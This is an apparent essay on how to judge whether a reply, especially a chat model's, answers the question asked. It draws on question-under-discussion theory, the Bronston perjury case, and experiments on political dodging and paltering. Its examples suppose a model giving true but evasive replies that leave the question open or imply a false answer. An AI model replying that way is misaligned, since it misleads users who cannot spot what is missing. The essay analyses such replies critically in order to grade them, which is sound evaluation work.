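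Suppose a chat model replies, "Only A, which is on the new disk. The new disk is twice as fast as the old one." On Van Kuppevelt's account, the second sentence can answer a question that the first one raised. Roberts's account allows this only if the disk's speed bears on which backups completed. Van Kuppevelt's looser rule describes real conversation better, but it makes it harder to say what is wrong with padding. *A Survey of QUD Models for Discourse Processing* (Fu 2025) reports a related criticism of Riester's version, that a connection of topic is hard to define formally and that a theory requiring only such a connection predicts less.

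Jonathan Ginzburg, who developed his account independently of Roberts, gives each participant a separate record of the conversation, with its own list of open questions. This helps describe misunderstandings. Suppose a user mentions a backup and a software update, then types "Did it finish?", meaning the update. The model interprets "it" as the backup and replies "Yes". On Ginzburg's account, the reply answers the question on the model's record but leaves the one on the user's record open. Roberts also allows participants to have different pictures of the conversation, but treats the mismatch as a defect in the context. Her stack then doesn't clearly settle whether the reply answers the question, because no single question is on top.

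Robert van Rooij (spelled "van Rooy" in the smoking example) proposed that the decision an asker faces helps determine what the question means. Potts's method of grouping situations by the best action uses a similar idea. If the decision alone determined the question, "Both ran again at six this morning and completed" would be a complete answer for the user who wants to know what to rerun, though under Roberts's original definition, it is not even a partial one.

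Here it seems better to side with Roberts. If anything that settles the user's decision counts as an answer, we can't distinguish answering the question from helping in some other way. The user may also have reasons for asking that the model doesn't know about. An auditor, for instance, might need to know what happened last night regardless of what happened this morning. The decision is most useful for choosing between readings that the user's words allow, such as one backup or all of them.

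### Can we always invent a question?

Any true reply answers some question. For example, "The run started on time" answers "Did the run start on time?" If we may choose the question after reading the reply, every reply is relevant, so the theory rules nothing out.

Roberts's rules place some limit on accommodation, because an accommodated question still has to fit the stack. The user's question is already on the stack, and "Did the run start on time?" does not fit, because a complete answer to it would not even partially answer the user's question. Roberts measures Relevance against the question on top, which is still the one the user typed, even if the start time partially answers a larger question underneath, such as "How did last night's run go?" A user could silently accept a change of question, but one who replies "So which one completed?" clearly has not.

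This defence doesn't work if nobody has typed a question, as in a news article or a message like "B failed again". Riester accepts that a sentence in isolation could answer at least as many questions as it has grammatical parts, and proposes four constraints to narrow the choice:

- The sentence must answer the question.
- The question may contain only material that the context has already supplied.
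- It should contain as much of that material as possible.
- If two parallel sentences answer the same question, it should contain what they have in common.

In one of Riester's examples, from a German radio interview, a politician says that her grandfather's condition was extremely bad in his last years, and then that he "literally suffocated". The second constraint excludes "Who literally suffocated?", because nobody had mentioned suffocation yet. Under the third, "What about him?" is better than "What happened?", because "him" refers back to the grandfather. "How bad was his condition?" would work as well or better. Riester argues that such variation is mostly harmless, because the remaining questions call for the same kind of answer.

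*Annotation Guidelines for Questions under Discussion and Information Structure* (Riester, Brunetti and De Kuthy, 2018) does not use stress or word order to find the question, so that other researchers can use the results to study stress and word order without circularity. Judging a chat model with this method would be circular for a different reason, because the first constraint guarantees that each sentence answers the question assigned to it. For the reply "The run started on time", the method would produce something like "What about last night's run?", and the reply would pass. The method can show which question a reply answers, but not whether the user was asking that question.

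To judge a reply fairly, we need evidence about the question that does not come from the reply. This evidence can come from the user's words, earlier turns, and any purpose the user has mentioned. The user's next turn can also help, since people tend to repeat a question they consider unanswered. And we can ask several people to write down the question before they see the reply, then check whether they agree.

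People only partly agree on which question a sentence in a written text answers, even when they can see the sentence. According to Fu, two trained annotators who applied Riester's method to an interview reached an average kappa of 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. In a separate collection of questions about news articles, judges found 41.8% of the questions from different annotators highly similar and 40.7% different in meaning. The constraints clearly rule out many questions, but they often leave more than one candidate. Most chats should be easier, because the user has typed at least part of the question.

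### Recovering the question automatically

*Discourse Analysis via Questions and Answers* (Ko, Wu and colleagues, 2023) presents the first program to recover unspoken questions across whole documents. The program treats each sentence after the first in a news article as the answer to a question that an earlier sentence raised. For example, one article says that a route out of Sarajevo was about to open, and a later sentence says that a ceasefire had made this possible. The question linking the two sentences is "Why can they open a route?"

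The program uses one language model to pick the earlier sentence, a second, GPT-2, to write ten candidate questions, and a third to choose the best one. Ko and colleagues trained it on more than 22,000 questions that people had written about 606 articles. Human judges then checked whether each question was plausible at that point in the article and whether the later sentence answered it. They judged 71.5% of the best version's questions plausible and found that the later sentence answered 78.8% of those, so about 56% passed both checks.

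The program often copied details from the answer into the question. For example, one article first mentions Hurricane Hugo in its third sentence, and the program might produce a question about Hurricane Hugo for that sentence to answer. No reader could have asked that question before reading the sentence. Ko and colleagues reduced the problem by replacing names in the answer with labels for the type of thing named.

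QUDeval, a 2023 dataset for testing such programs, turned this into an explicit criterion. As Fu describes it, the dataset contains judgements of 2,190 questions about 51 news articles, on four points:

- whether the question is well formed and relevant to the article
- whether the main part of the sentence answers it
- whether it uses only ideas that the earlier text introduced or implied
- whether it is closely related to the earlier sentence that is supposed to have raised it

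These programs link pairs of sentences, but they don't work out the structure in Roberts's stack, where answering smaller questions helps answer larger ones. Fu found in early 2025 that nobody had yet built a full program for that.

More recently, researchers have studied whether we can predict the question before seeing the answer, which is closer to a chat model's task. In 2024, Wu and colleagues had language models write questions that a reader might have at some point in a text. Questions that people rated as more important were more likely to be answered later in the text. The rank correlation was 0.59 for news articles and 0.74 for TED talks, where 1 means the two rankings match perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated.

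The relationship between how much a question matters and whether it gets answered is much weaker in conversation. Decker, Amblard and Breitholtz (2026), in *Do we need to answer that question?*, repeated the experiment with 60 dialogues from the British National Corpus, ranging from casual chats to interviews, committee meetings and broadcasts. Mistral-7B, a small language model, generated 7,124 questions. Two annotators rated how much each question mattered given only the earlier turns, then judged from the full dialogue whether later turns answered it. The correlation between the two ratings was between 0.19 and 0.24. Most questions never got an answer, and the average score was 0.38 on a scale from 0 (not answered) to 2 (fully answered).

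Part of the explanation is probably that the annotators were outsiders who couldn't see the room or know what the speakers knew about each other. They gave the same importance score only 51% of the time. The result is also less discouraging than the correlation suggests, because the average score rose to 1.41 when both annotators thought a question had to be answered. So it seems reasonable to rely on a question that several people independently consider unavoidable, but not on one that seems plausible to only one reader. We should be careful about applying this to chatbots, since the recordings date from the early 1990s and are all of people talking to each other.

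Two other recent datasets test related abilities. *Multimodal QUD* (2026) collects questions raised by figures in scientific papers. Its labels distinguish figures that are useful for a question from figures that answer it. In one example, about overlapping groups of tweets, the figure is useful but does not contain the answer.

*DRInQ* (2026) is closer to the problem a chat model faces. It keeps the words of a question fixed, changes the context, and asks a model to choose the one reading that fits from several plausible ones. The words alone aren't enough to decide. For example, "Have you done your homework?" might be a request for information, but from a parent whose child has just asked to watch television, it could mean "You can't watch yet". The test always supplies enough context to settle the meaning, but a user's first message often doesn't. When it doesn't, the model may have to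 ask what the user wants to know.

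## How can a true reply answer a different question?

In the backup example, "The run started on time" rules out as many situations as "B did not" does, but it rules out one situation in each row of the table, so all four complete answers are still possible.

Philosophers describe the difference in terms of subject matter, or what a sentence is about. In two papers from 1988, David Lewis started from the idea that two situations can be exactly alike in one respect, however much they differ in others. Situations 3 and 4 are exactly alike in which backups completed, since only A did in both, although the run started on time in one and late in the other. Grouping together all the situations that are alike in this respect gives a partition. Plebani and Spolaore (2021), in *Subject Matter*, note that a subject matter in Lewis's sense is therefore a question, provided we identify a question with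 its complete answers.

On Lewis's definition, a statement is entirely about a subject matter if it never differs in truth between two situations that are alike with respect to that subject matter. "B did not" is entirely about which backups completed, because it has the same truth value throughout each row of the table. "The run started on time" is not entirely about which backups completed, because it is true in situation 3 and false in situation 4, which are in the same row. It is entirely about the start time, which divides the table into columns.

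A reply can answer a question without being entirely about the question's subject matter. "Only A, and the run started on time" answers the question of which backups completed, although half of it concerns the start time. "Each backup either completed or did not" passes Lewis's test but answers nothing, because it is true in every row. To rule out a row, a reply has to imply something informative that is entirely about which backups completed. "Only A, and the run started on time" does this because it implies "Only A", while "The run started on time" implies nothing of that kind.

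In *Aboutness*, Yablo says that a sentence's subject matter consists of the ways it could be true or false. "At least one completed" could be true because A completed or because B did, and these ways overlap if both completed. This lets us start with a reply and work out which question it addresses. If "The run started on time" is true, it is true because of when the run began, whatever happened to the backups.

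### Five kinds of mismatch

A true reply can miss the question in at least five ways:

| Relation to the question asked | Question asked | Reply | Question the reply answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | Which backups completed? | "The run started on time" | Did the run start on time? |
| Coarser | Which city does she live in? | "In Europe" | Which continent does she live in? |
| Finer | Which country does she live in? | "In Kazan" | Which city does she live in? |
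| Crossing | How many of the 100 villagers are over 65? | "40% are retired" | How many are retired? |
| Same things, identified differently | Which of these two cards wins? | "The Ace of Spades" | Which suit wins? |

Two questions are unrelated if every complete answer to one is compatible with every complete answer to the other. Adding detail to an answer to one doesn't help answer the other. The user learns no more about the backups from "The run started three seconds after two" than from "The run started on time".

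Whether two questions are unrelated depends on the common ground. In an example from Potts, one person asks "Do we have a quiz today?" and another replies "It's rainy outside". This would normally change the subject, but if both speakers know that there is always a quiz in bad weather, the reply means yes.

A less specific reply is normally a partial answer. Potts imagines that Barbara lives in one of eight cities, four in Russia and four in the United States. If someone asks which city, "Well, she lives in RUSSIA" narrows the options to four. If the asker already knew the country, the reply would rule out nothing. The "well" and the stress signal that the reply is incomplete. Potts quotes the linguist Zeevat, who wrote in 1994 that a proper partial answer signals that it answers a weaker question and leaves the hearer to work out which one. Without a signal, the asker can't tell whether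 the speaker doesn't know the city, is hiding it, or thinks the country is enough. A chat model can write "I only know the country", and then its reply is not a dodge.

A reply that is more specific than the question requires contains the answer, but the asker may not be able to extract it. "In Kazan" tells you the country only if you know where Kazan is. The extra detail can also be distracting. In an example Potts borrows from Grice, someone asks whether C is happy in his new job and is told "Yes, and he hasn't been to prison", which answers the question but gives the asker a new worry. In other cases the detail is what the asker needs next. Potts quotes a player in a card-collecting game who asks whether a partner has found anything and is told "yep, h at the top exit". The players have to retrieve particular cards, so with the location given, the asker doesn't need a second question to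 find it.

Crossing questions are harder to spot. "40% are retired" means that 40 of the 100 villagers are retired, but some people retire before 65 and others work past it. If we don't know how many do either, any number of villagers from 0 to 100 could be over 65. Suppose everyone knows that at most 10 retired villagers are 65 or younger, and that at most 5 villagers over 65 have not retired. Then between 30 and 45 villagers are over 65. The reply rules out 85 of the 101 possible answers, but only with the help of those two assumptions. I expect readers to miss this mismatch more often than the others, because the reply is a number, as the question requires, and 40 is a plausible one.

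Apart from trivial cases, these four relations are the only ways two partitions of the same situations can differ. The fifth mismatch arises earlier, when we decide which partition the question's words stand for.

### Two cards and a taxi

Aloni's *Concealed questions under cover* describes a game with two face-down cards, the Ace of Hearts and the Ace of Spades. You win ten euros for choosing the Ace of Spades and lose ten for choosing the Ace of Hearts. You know which card wins in the sense that you know it is the Ace of Spades, but not in the sense of knowing whether it is the card on the left or the one on the right.

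The Ace of Spades could be on the left or on the right. If we identify the cards by position, "Which card wins?" has a different answer in each situation, and "The Ace of Spades" doesn't tell us which situation we are in. If we identify them by suit, the question has the same answer in both situations, because the rules of the game already settle it. The reply is true and names the winning card, but it doesn't help someone about to choose between the left and right cards.

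Aloni's remedy in *Questions Under Cover* is to tie each question to a particular way of identifying the things it concerns. As Kobayashi and Flor summarise the proposal in *Quantification Uncovered*, "which card" ranges over descriptions of cards, and these must form what Aloni calls a conceptual cover, meaning that in every situation each card fits exactly one description. With two cards, "the card on the left" and "the card on the right" form a cover, but "the card on the left" and "the Ace of Spades" do not, because if the Ace of Spades is on the left, both describe that card and neither describes the other.

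A programmer who asks a chat model "Which file is causing the crash?" could get the reply "The one with the bug in it", which is true but doesn't tell the programmer which file it is. "The file you changed last" is better, but only if the programmer remembers which file that was.

Jonathan Ginzburg showed in 1995 that the same reply can be enough for one asker and not for another. In his example, a flight attendant asks Jill, who is about to step off a plane, whether she knows where she is. Jill replies "Helsinki", and the attendant is satisfied. Later, a taxi driver asks her the same thing as she is about to get out of his taxi. She again replies "Helsinki", and he concludes that she doesn't really know where she is.

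The taxi driver presumably has streets in mind, so "Helsinki" is too coarse. Askers also differ in the kind of description they want. Potts, in *Goal-driven Answers in the Cards Dialogue Corpus*, lists replies to "Where are you?" that are each good enough on some occasions, including "my office", "California", "Linguistics" and "still working on the introduction". "Linguistics" identifies a place by its department, and the reply about the introduction isn't about a place at all. Ginzburg's explanation is that the goal of the conversation determines which replies resolve the question. So if a user asks a chat model "Where is this error coming from?", we can't list the possible answers until we know whether the user wants a line number or a cause.

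### Evidence without an answer

In practice, the start time could help answer the question about the backups, though we have so far assumed that it doesn't. Suppose on-time and late starts are equally likely, and B completes with probability 0.9 after an on-time start and 0.5 after a late one. Before the user hears anything, the probability that B completed is 0.7, the average of the two.

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty, and a toss whose result is already known has none. For a yes/no question where "yes" has probability *p*, the uncertainty in bits is −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*).

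| What the user knows | Probability that B completed | Uncertainty in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the start | 0.7 | 0.88 |
| "The run started on time" | 0.9 | 0.47 |
| "The run started late" | 0.5 | 1.00 |

The reply "The run started on time" cuts the user's uncertainty almost in half, but B may still have failed. The reply "The run started late" is also evidence, but it leaves the user less certain than before. Averaged over the two replies, learning the start time removes only about 0.15 bits of uncertainty.

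In *Notions of At-issueness*, Koev adopts a simple form of the probability-based view of relevance, on which a reply is relevant if it changes the probability of a possible answer by any amount. One of his examples is the question "Is Miley's favorite color lime green?" with the reply "Liam doesn't think so". Liam could be wrong, so the reply rules nothing out, but it makes "no" more likely. Koev argues that a definition based only on ruling out answers would wrongly treat the reply as irrelevant. He seems right about relevance, but his definition would be far too weak as a standard for answering, since a change in probability from 0.7 to 0.701 would meet it.

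Whether a reply gives only evidence or an answer depends on what the participants take for granted. Koev also discusses the question "Is Avi old enough to drink?" and the reply "He is twenty-two". Given a drinking age of 21, the reply rules out "no". Likewise, if everyone knew that B always completes after an on-time start, "The run started on time" would establish that B completed.

Insisting on certainty is fair, even though "B completed" also usually rests on fallible evidence, such as a log file. A speaker who says "B completed" takes a position on the question and is wrong if B failed, whereas one who says "The run started on time" takes no position, because that can be true whether B completed or failed.

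Evidence is good enough to act on when further certainty would not be worth the effort of getting it. Suppose rerunning B takes an hour, and the user would lose five hours of work if the backup were missing. Before the reply, the expected loss from not rerunning B is 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 hours, so the user should rerun it. After the user hears that the run started on time, the expected loss falls to half an hour, and the user can reasonably leave B alone. If a missing backup would lose the user 100 hours, the user should rerun B either way. With these probabilities, the reply changes the decision only if a missing backup would lose the user between about 3.3 and 10 times as many hours as a rerun takes.

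Even in the five-hour case, checking the log is worthwhile if it takes less than 24 minutes. A user who knew for certain whether B completed would rerun it only if it had failed, which would take an expected 6 minutes instead of 30. For a question about the future, such as whether B will complete tonight, a probability may be the best available answer.

This assumes the user knows the two success rates. A user who doesn't may take "The run started on time" to mean that everything went well. If a model has only this evidence, its reply should therefore make clear how strong the evidence is: "I can't see whether B completed, but the run started on time, and about nine in ten such runs succeed."

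### The Swiss bank account

The best-known legal case about a true reply to a different question is *Bronston v. United States*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1973. Samuel Bronston was a film producer whose company had sought protection from its creditors. At a hearing in 1966, he was under oath when a creditor's lawyer asked whether he had any Swiss bank accounts. He said no. The lawyer asked, "Have you ever?" Bronston replied, "The company had an account there for about six months, in Zurich."

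All of this was true, but Bronston had also held a personal account in Geneva for nearly five years and had written cheques on it totalling more than $180,000.

Bronston replied that the company had once had a Swiss account, which left open whether he had ever had one himself. Yet his reply strongly suggested that he had not. Chief Justice Burger explained why in a footnote to his opinion for the Court. A questioner assumes that a competent witness doesn't give irrelevant answers, and so looks for a reason to mention the company. The obvious reason would be that Bronston had no account of his own to report.

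A jury convicted Bronston of perjury, and an appeals court upheld the conviction. Oakes (1971), in *United States v. Bronston*, held that a half-truth counts as perjury when a witness intentionally gives it in place of a proper answer and it implies something false. He also thought the words "the company" showed Bronston had understood the question to include him personally. Judge Lumbard dissented, arguing that a true statement is not perjury however badly it fits the question. He asked whether Bronston could have been convicted for replying, "My daughter attended school in Switzerland".

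The Supreme Court unanimously agreed with Lumbard. The perjury statute applies to a witness who states something he does not believe, and Burger refused to extend it to a witness who only implies it. He accepted that people might reasonably draw the implication in casual conversation, but a lawyer in court can ask a follow-up question, which would have exposed the evasion. Burger also worried that witnesses would be afraid to testify if juries could convict them by guessing what they had meant to suggest.

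Burger did, however, think that we have to judge an answer's truth against the question it is supposed to answer. The trial judge had given the jury the example of someone who entered a store 50 times in a day and, when asked how many times, said five. Burger doubted that this reply was even "technically true". Schoubye and Stokke, in *What is Said?*, defend a general version of this idea, using an example from earlier philosophers. Smith weighs 80 kg on his bathroom scale, undressed and before breakfast. "Smith weighs 80 kg" is true if his colleagues want to know how his diet is going. It is false, and dangerous, if he is standing in a heavy coat outside a lift that can take only another 80 kg.

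Critics say the ruling rewards skilful evasion. Robbins (2019), in *Perjury by Omission*, argues that it expects questioners to read minds, and wants Congress to extend perjury to intentionally misleading or incomplete testimony. López (2021), in *Did Samuel Bronston Commit Perjury?*, objects that the ruling leaves little of the promise to tell "the whole truth". López also points out that people rarely put everything they assert into words. "I did" asserts nothing until we supply the rest from the question. López argues that we should likewise supply a "no" before Bronston's remark about the company, in which case he did answer the question, and his answer was false.

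Supplying the missing word would turn a dodge into an ordinary false answer, but the word is harder to recover than López suggests. If "you" covered Bronston's company as well as Bronston himself, the natural word to supply would be "yes". Bronston's lawyers argued that the question was ambiguous in this way. To choose "no", we have to assume that Bronston was trying to be helpful, which is the assumption that misled the lawyer questioning him.

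López (2023), in *The Whole Truth?*, is more cautious than he was two years earlier. He argues against Robbins's proposal, partly because people in experiments disagree about which statements are misleading and whether to class them with lies. He also reports the main defence of the ruling, from the legal scholars Lawrence Solan and Peter Tiersma, which is that the questioner has far more power than the witness, who may mislead by accident.

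López reads Burger's footnote about the store as limiting the ruling to replies that an alert questioner could recognise as evasive. An appeals court took a similar view in 1998, in *United States v. DeZarn*. An investigator asked DeZarn whether a "Preakness Party" held in 1991 had been a political fundraiser, and he replied "Absolutely not". There had been no fundraising at the 1991 gathering, so his reply was true of the year the investigator named. But the party they were both talking about was held in 1990 and had been a fundraiser, and the court found that the context made clear which party was meant. It upheld his conviction because he had given a direct answer to a question he understood.

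The most useful part of *Bronston* for chat models may be another of Burger's footnotes, which explains why fraud law is stricter than perjury law. People who commit fraud choose which true statements to present, so the law can punish them for the false impression those statements create. In court, the lawyers largely control what information comes out. A chat model's user can ask follow-up questions, as a lawyer can, but has no training in cross-examination and often doesn't know enough to notice what is missing. The model determines what its reply includes. So whatever we think of the ruling, the fraud standard is a better guide than the perjury standard to what we should expect from a model's replies.

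### A five-step test

Suppose a hotel guest asks a chat model, "Does the hotel have its own parking?", and the model replies, "There's a public car park across the road." We can check the reply in five steps:

1. **State the question asked.** The guest wants to know whether the hotel has its own parking.
2. **List its cells.** There are two: it does, or it doesn't.
3. **State the question the reply answers.** This is something like "Is there public parking nearby?"
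4. **See which cells survive.** Both do, because hotels with and without parking can have a public car park across the road.
5. **Name any background assumption needed to connect them.** The reply implies "no" if we assume that the model would have mentioned the hotel's own parking if there were any.

It matters what kind of assumption a reply relies on. "He is twenty-two" relies on a fact about the drinking age, which anyone can check. The reply about the car park relies on the model being informed and forthcoming, which is what the lawyer assumed about Bronston. Potts gives an example where this assumption fails. Someone who has lost a wallet asks a friend, who has it in his pocket, whether he knows where it is. The friend replies, "I saw it on the kitchen table earlier," which sounds like "No, but you could try the kitchen."

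People often rely on each other to be helpful, and this usually works. Potts also quotes an exchange in which someone asks whether fire is coming through a roof yet and hears, "We have a lot of hot embers blowing through." A bare "No" would have been very unhelpful. But a grader checking whether a model answers questions shouldn't assume the model is being forthcoming, since that is part of what the grader is testing. The grader should record the car park reply as leaving the question open, even if most guests would correctly take it as a "no".

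Stating which question the reply answers doesn't affect this verdict, but it helps to show what to ask for next. After a coarser reply, the user needs more detail. After a crossing reply, they need either the right figure or an explanation of how the two quantities are related. If the reply identifies something in an unhelpful way, they need another description of it.

The verdict depends most on the first step. If the guest had asked "Is there parking?" and only wanted somewhere to leave the car, "There's a public car park across the road" would be a complete answer. So two graders who disagree about a reply should compare what they wrote for the first step before discussing the other steps.

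## Do people notice when a speaker answers a different question?

People seldom check replies as carefully as the five-step test requires, and they can often fail to notice when a speaker fluently answers a similar question instead. The main evidence comes from four experiments in *The Artful Dodger* (Rogers and Norton, 2011).

### Four experiments with a mock debate

In the first experiment, 333 people watched a four-minute video of a mock political debate. One speaker answered a question about education, then a second got a question about either health care or illegal drugs. He gave the same answer in both versions, about the cost of health care. Viewers then tried to identify the question he had been asked from four options: education, health care, drugs and the War on Terror.

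When the speaker answered the question he was asked, 85% of viewers correctly picked that question. When he was asked about drugs, only 45% picked correctly, and 40% thought he had been asked about health care.

Instructions strongly affected whether viewers remembered the question. Before the video, some viewers were told only that they would have to answer questions about it, some were told to notice how much they liked the speakers, and some were told to check whether the speakers answered. In the drugs version, 39% of the first group, 25% of the second and 69% of the third remembered the question. The difference between the first two groups was not statistically significant, which fits Rogers and Norton's view that people judge the speaker by default. Even viewers told to check remembered the question less often when the speaker dodged it. The paper's totals imply that about 89% of them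 remembered the health care question, which the speaker did answer.

The answer was easy to classify. When 48 other people read it in a pretest and chose the question it fitted best from the same four options, 94% chose health care.

The table shows how many people remembered the second speaker's question in each experiment.

| Experiment | He answered the question asked | He answered a similar question |
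|---|---|---|
| 1, no special instructions | 88% | 39% |
| 1, told to judge the speakers | 78% | 25% |
| 1, told to check for answers | about 89% | 69% |
| 2, sound only | 82% | 54% |
| 3, video | 84% | 67% |
| 4, question not on screen | 85% | 39% |
| 4, question on screen | 95% | 88% |

The second experiment, with 243 people, added a more obvious dodge, in which the speaker gave his health care answer to a question about the War on Terror. This time 70% remembered the question. Listeners also rated, from 1 to 6, how much they trusted and liked him and how honest and capable he seemed. He averaged 3.46 when he answered the question asked and 3.28 when he dodged the question about drugs, a difference too small to be significant. He averaged 2.75 when he dodged the question about terrorism.

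Neither dodge answers the question, since the speaker talks about the cost of health care and never says what worries him about drugs or terrorism. But a separate group of 48 people had rated drugs as much more closely related to health care than terrorism is. So listeners seem to be fairly good at noticing a change of subject, but much worse at noticing when a reply on a related subject doesn't answer the question.

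The third experiment, with 275 people, compared a fluent dodge with a halting answer. In the halting version, the speaker answered the health care question in the same words as before but added pauses, "um"s and "uh"s. People rated him lower on average for this answer (2.78) than for the fluent dodge (3.24) or the fluent answer (3.31).

In the fourth experiment, with 288 people, half the viewers could read the question on the screen while the speaker was answering. This raised recall of the question after a dodge from 39% to 88%. Broadcasters sometimes put the question on screen too, but Rogers and Norton warn that a vague caption such as "the economy" might help a dodger, because his answer could fit the caption without fitting the question.

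### Is forgetting the question the same as missing the dodge?

Rogers and Norton counted a dodge as detected if the listener could pick out the original question. Listeners in these experiments did not have to say whether the speaker had answered it. The measure can therefore miss a dodge that a listener noticed, or count one that the listener did not notice.

Some people who picked the right question were guessing. In the drugs version of the first experiment, 15% of viewers chose education or the War on Terror, which they had no reason to choose. If guesses were spread evenly across the four options, lucky guesses account for seven or eight percentage points of the 45% who picked the right question.

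People can also remember a question without noticing, or minding, that the reply doesn't answer it. The ratings in the second experiment suggest that this happened with the drugs version, where listeners who remembered the question rated the speaker no lower than those who forgot it (a correlation of 0.08). In the terrorism version, listeners who remembered the question did rate him lower (−0.49). If this reading is right, measuring recall overstates how well people spot dodges.

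However, some viewers may have noticed the dodge at the time and later forgotten the question. Rogers and Norton also acknowledge that an answer may change how people remember the question. The strongest evidence is therefore the share of people who thought the drugs question had been about health care, which ranged from 24% to 44% when the question was not on the screen. These people ended up believing that the speaker had answered the question, whether or not they noticed the dodge at the time.

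The fourth experiment has a related weakness. The caption clearly improved memory of the question, but anyone who can read a question for a couple of minutes will remember it better, whether or not they compare it with the answer. Only asking participants directly about the reply could show that the caption improved their judgement of it.

The size of the effect is also uncertain. The first, third and fourth experiments used the same video of the dodge, but recall without special instructions or a caption was 39%, 67% and 39%.

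*Politicians* (Fradera, 2017) describes the closest thing to a replication, two experiments by the communication researcher David Clementson. He filmed an actor playing a politician who dodged one of a reporter's questions, either by switching topics or by openly declining to answer with "no comment". Both tactics made viewers trust the politician less, among 200 students and among 200 older adults. This agrees with the result for the terrorism question, but it tests the subtler dodge only if the new topic was close to the old one.

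People also make the opposite mistake and see a dodge where there was none. Clementson (2016), in *Why Do We Think Politicians Are So Evasive?*, examined 810 questions and answers from US presidential debates. According to Scientific American, candidates accused each other of dodging 51 times, but the accused had gone off topic only a third of the time and had always at least mentioned the topic. Clementson concludes that most of the accusations were unfair. That doesn't follow if a candidate can stay on topic without answering, as the speaker asked about the backups did by replying "The run started on time."

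### Why speakers dodge

The psychologist Janet Bavelas and her group attributed evasive answers to the situation rather than the speaker's character. In their theory, people equivocate when every direct answer would have bad consequences. For instance, someone who dislikes a friend's present would have to lie or hurt the friend's feelings if they answered directly. Saying "You shouldn't have!" avoids both.

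Bavelas, Black and colleagues (1986), in *A Situational Explanation of Discourse*, measure how far a message departs from plain speaking by asking four questions about it:

- **Sender:** is it the speaker's own opinion?
- **Content:** is it clear what the speaker is saying?
- **Receiver:** is it addressed to the person who asked?
- **Context:** is it a direct answer to the question?

A dodge can do well on the first three. "The run started on time" is clear, sincere and addressed to the user, and fails only on context. Context also gave the most consistent result across the group's first 19 experiments, in which the conflict always made replies less direct.

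In one of these experiments, students imagined that they were members of parliament and that a reporter had asked which of two highway routes they preferred. They named a route when it was clearly better and popular with voters, but when voters were evenly split, they wrote vague replies that didn't answer the question, even though they had plenty of time to choose their words.

Bavelas and colleagues then tested the idea on real politicians, at the 1984 leadership convention of the Liberal Party of Canada. They asked delegates whether the party could win the next election under the front-runner, John Turner. Turner's supporters could easily say yes. Supporters of his rival, Jean Chrétien, had to either cast doubt on their party's chances or concede a point to Turner. Chrétien's supporters took longer to begin their replies (1.8 seconds versus 0.75), and lay judges rated their replies as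 less direct.

This evidence is thin because the comparison rests on six replies from each side. One reply also gives reason to doubt the judges' ratings. A Chrétien supporter began, "Ah no. I really don't", then talked at length about the west, the east and Alberta. The judges rated this reply the least direct of the twelve, although its opening words completely answer the question. They may have been reacting to the rambling that followed.

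The theory's boldest claim is that people equivocate only in such conflicts. According to the publisher's description of *Equivocal Communication* (1990), the group's later book, several hundred experiments support this claim. It is plausible for deliberate evasion. But speakers also answer the wrong question because they misheard it or have only part of the information, and a listener who has only the reply can't tell these cases apart.

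### How often politicians answer

The psychologist Peter Bull worked out a way to count answers in political interviews. He treats any request for information as a question, whatever its grammar (Waddle and Bull, 2020, *You're Important, Jeremy, but Not That Important*). For example, when the interviewer Jeremy Paxman followed a question about net migration with "Non-EU migrants?", that counted as a question although it has no verb.

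Bull then sorts responses into three classes. A reply explicitly gives the information requested, and a non-reply doesn't give it. Intermediate replies include partial answers, answers the politician only implies, and answers the interviewer cuts off. "Only A" would be a reply, "B did not" would be an intermediate reply, and "The run started on time" would be a non-reply.

The reply rate is the percentage of questions that get a full reply:

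| Interviews | Reply rate |
|---|---|
| 17 with mostly leading British politicians, 1984–1987 (Harris) | 39.3% |
| 33 with leading British politicians, 1987–1992 (Bull) | 45.6% |
| Japanese national politicians, 2012–2013 (Feldman, Kinoshita and Bull) | 41.4% |
| 26 with British party leaders, 2015 and 2017 (Waddle and Bull) | 37.7% |

In the most recent set, Waddle and Bull agreed well on which responses were replies, with a kappa of 0.77.

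Only full replies count toward the reply rate. Partial answers and interruptions lower it, so it doesn't show that politicians dodge about 60% of questions. Waddle and Bull also count a repeated question as a new one. If an interviewer asks a question four times before getting an answer, the reply rate for that exchange is 25%, even though the audience eventually heard the answer.

Answer rates are much lower in Prime Minister's Questions, the regular session in which British MPs question the prime minister. In *The evasive communicative style of Theresa May*, Bull found that in her first term May fully answered 11% of the opposition leader's questions. Of her other responses, 43% ignored the question and 26% answered a modified version of it. Bull considers answering a modified question perhaps the most covert tactic, because it looks like an answer.

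Even professional interviewers let some evasions go. Waddle and Bull found 38 responses in which a party leader made a personal remark to the interviewer without fully answering the question. For example, when Paxman repeated a stranger's claim that Vladimir Putin would flatten Ed Miliband, Miliband asked whether the stranger had been David Cameron. Interviewers returned to the question after only 14 of the 38 remarks. Without a comparable figure for evasions that contained no personal remark, we can't tell how much the remarks helped the leaders avoid being asked again.

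### When the listener finds out

Besides leaving a question open, a dodge can lead the listener to a false answer, as Bronston's remark about his company did. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) defines paltering as the active use of true statements to create a false impression. Its experiments show how people judge a palterer before and after they learn the truth.

In one study, 80 students each played the owner of land worth far more to a commercial developer than to a residential one. The buyer, who was secretly working for the researchers, planned to use it commercially. When the student asked about the buyer's plans, the buyer told the truth, lied, or paltered, which means misleading someone with a true statement, such as "We have only ever developed residential property before."

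| What the buyer did | Students who realised the plan was commercial | Average lowest price they would accept | Trust before learning the truth (1–7) | Honesty rating afterwards (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Told the truth | 92% | $53.6 million | 4.67 | 5.99 |
| Paltered | 8% | $46.5 million | 5.05 | 2.98 |
| Lied | 3% | $45.2 million | 4.82 | 2.32 |

The palter left both possibilities open, but it misled the students almost as well as the lie did. Before learning the truth, the students trusted all three kinds of buyer about equally. Afterwards, they judged the palterer nearly as harshly as the liar, and the difference was not significant.

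A second experiment, with 155 people who read about a similar sale online, gave much the same result. On a scale where 7 is the most unethical, people who learned the buyer's real plans rated the palterer 4.49 and the liar 4.45, compared with 3.58 for an honest buyer. FORRT's *Artful paltering*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records that another team replicated the lack of a significant difference between palterer and liar in 2023. This is weaker evidence than a finding that people judge the two equally.

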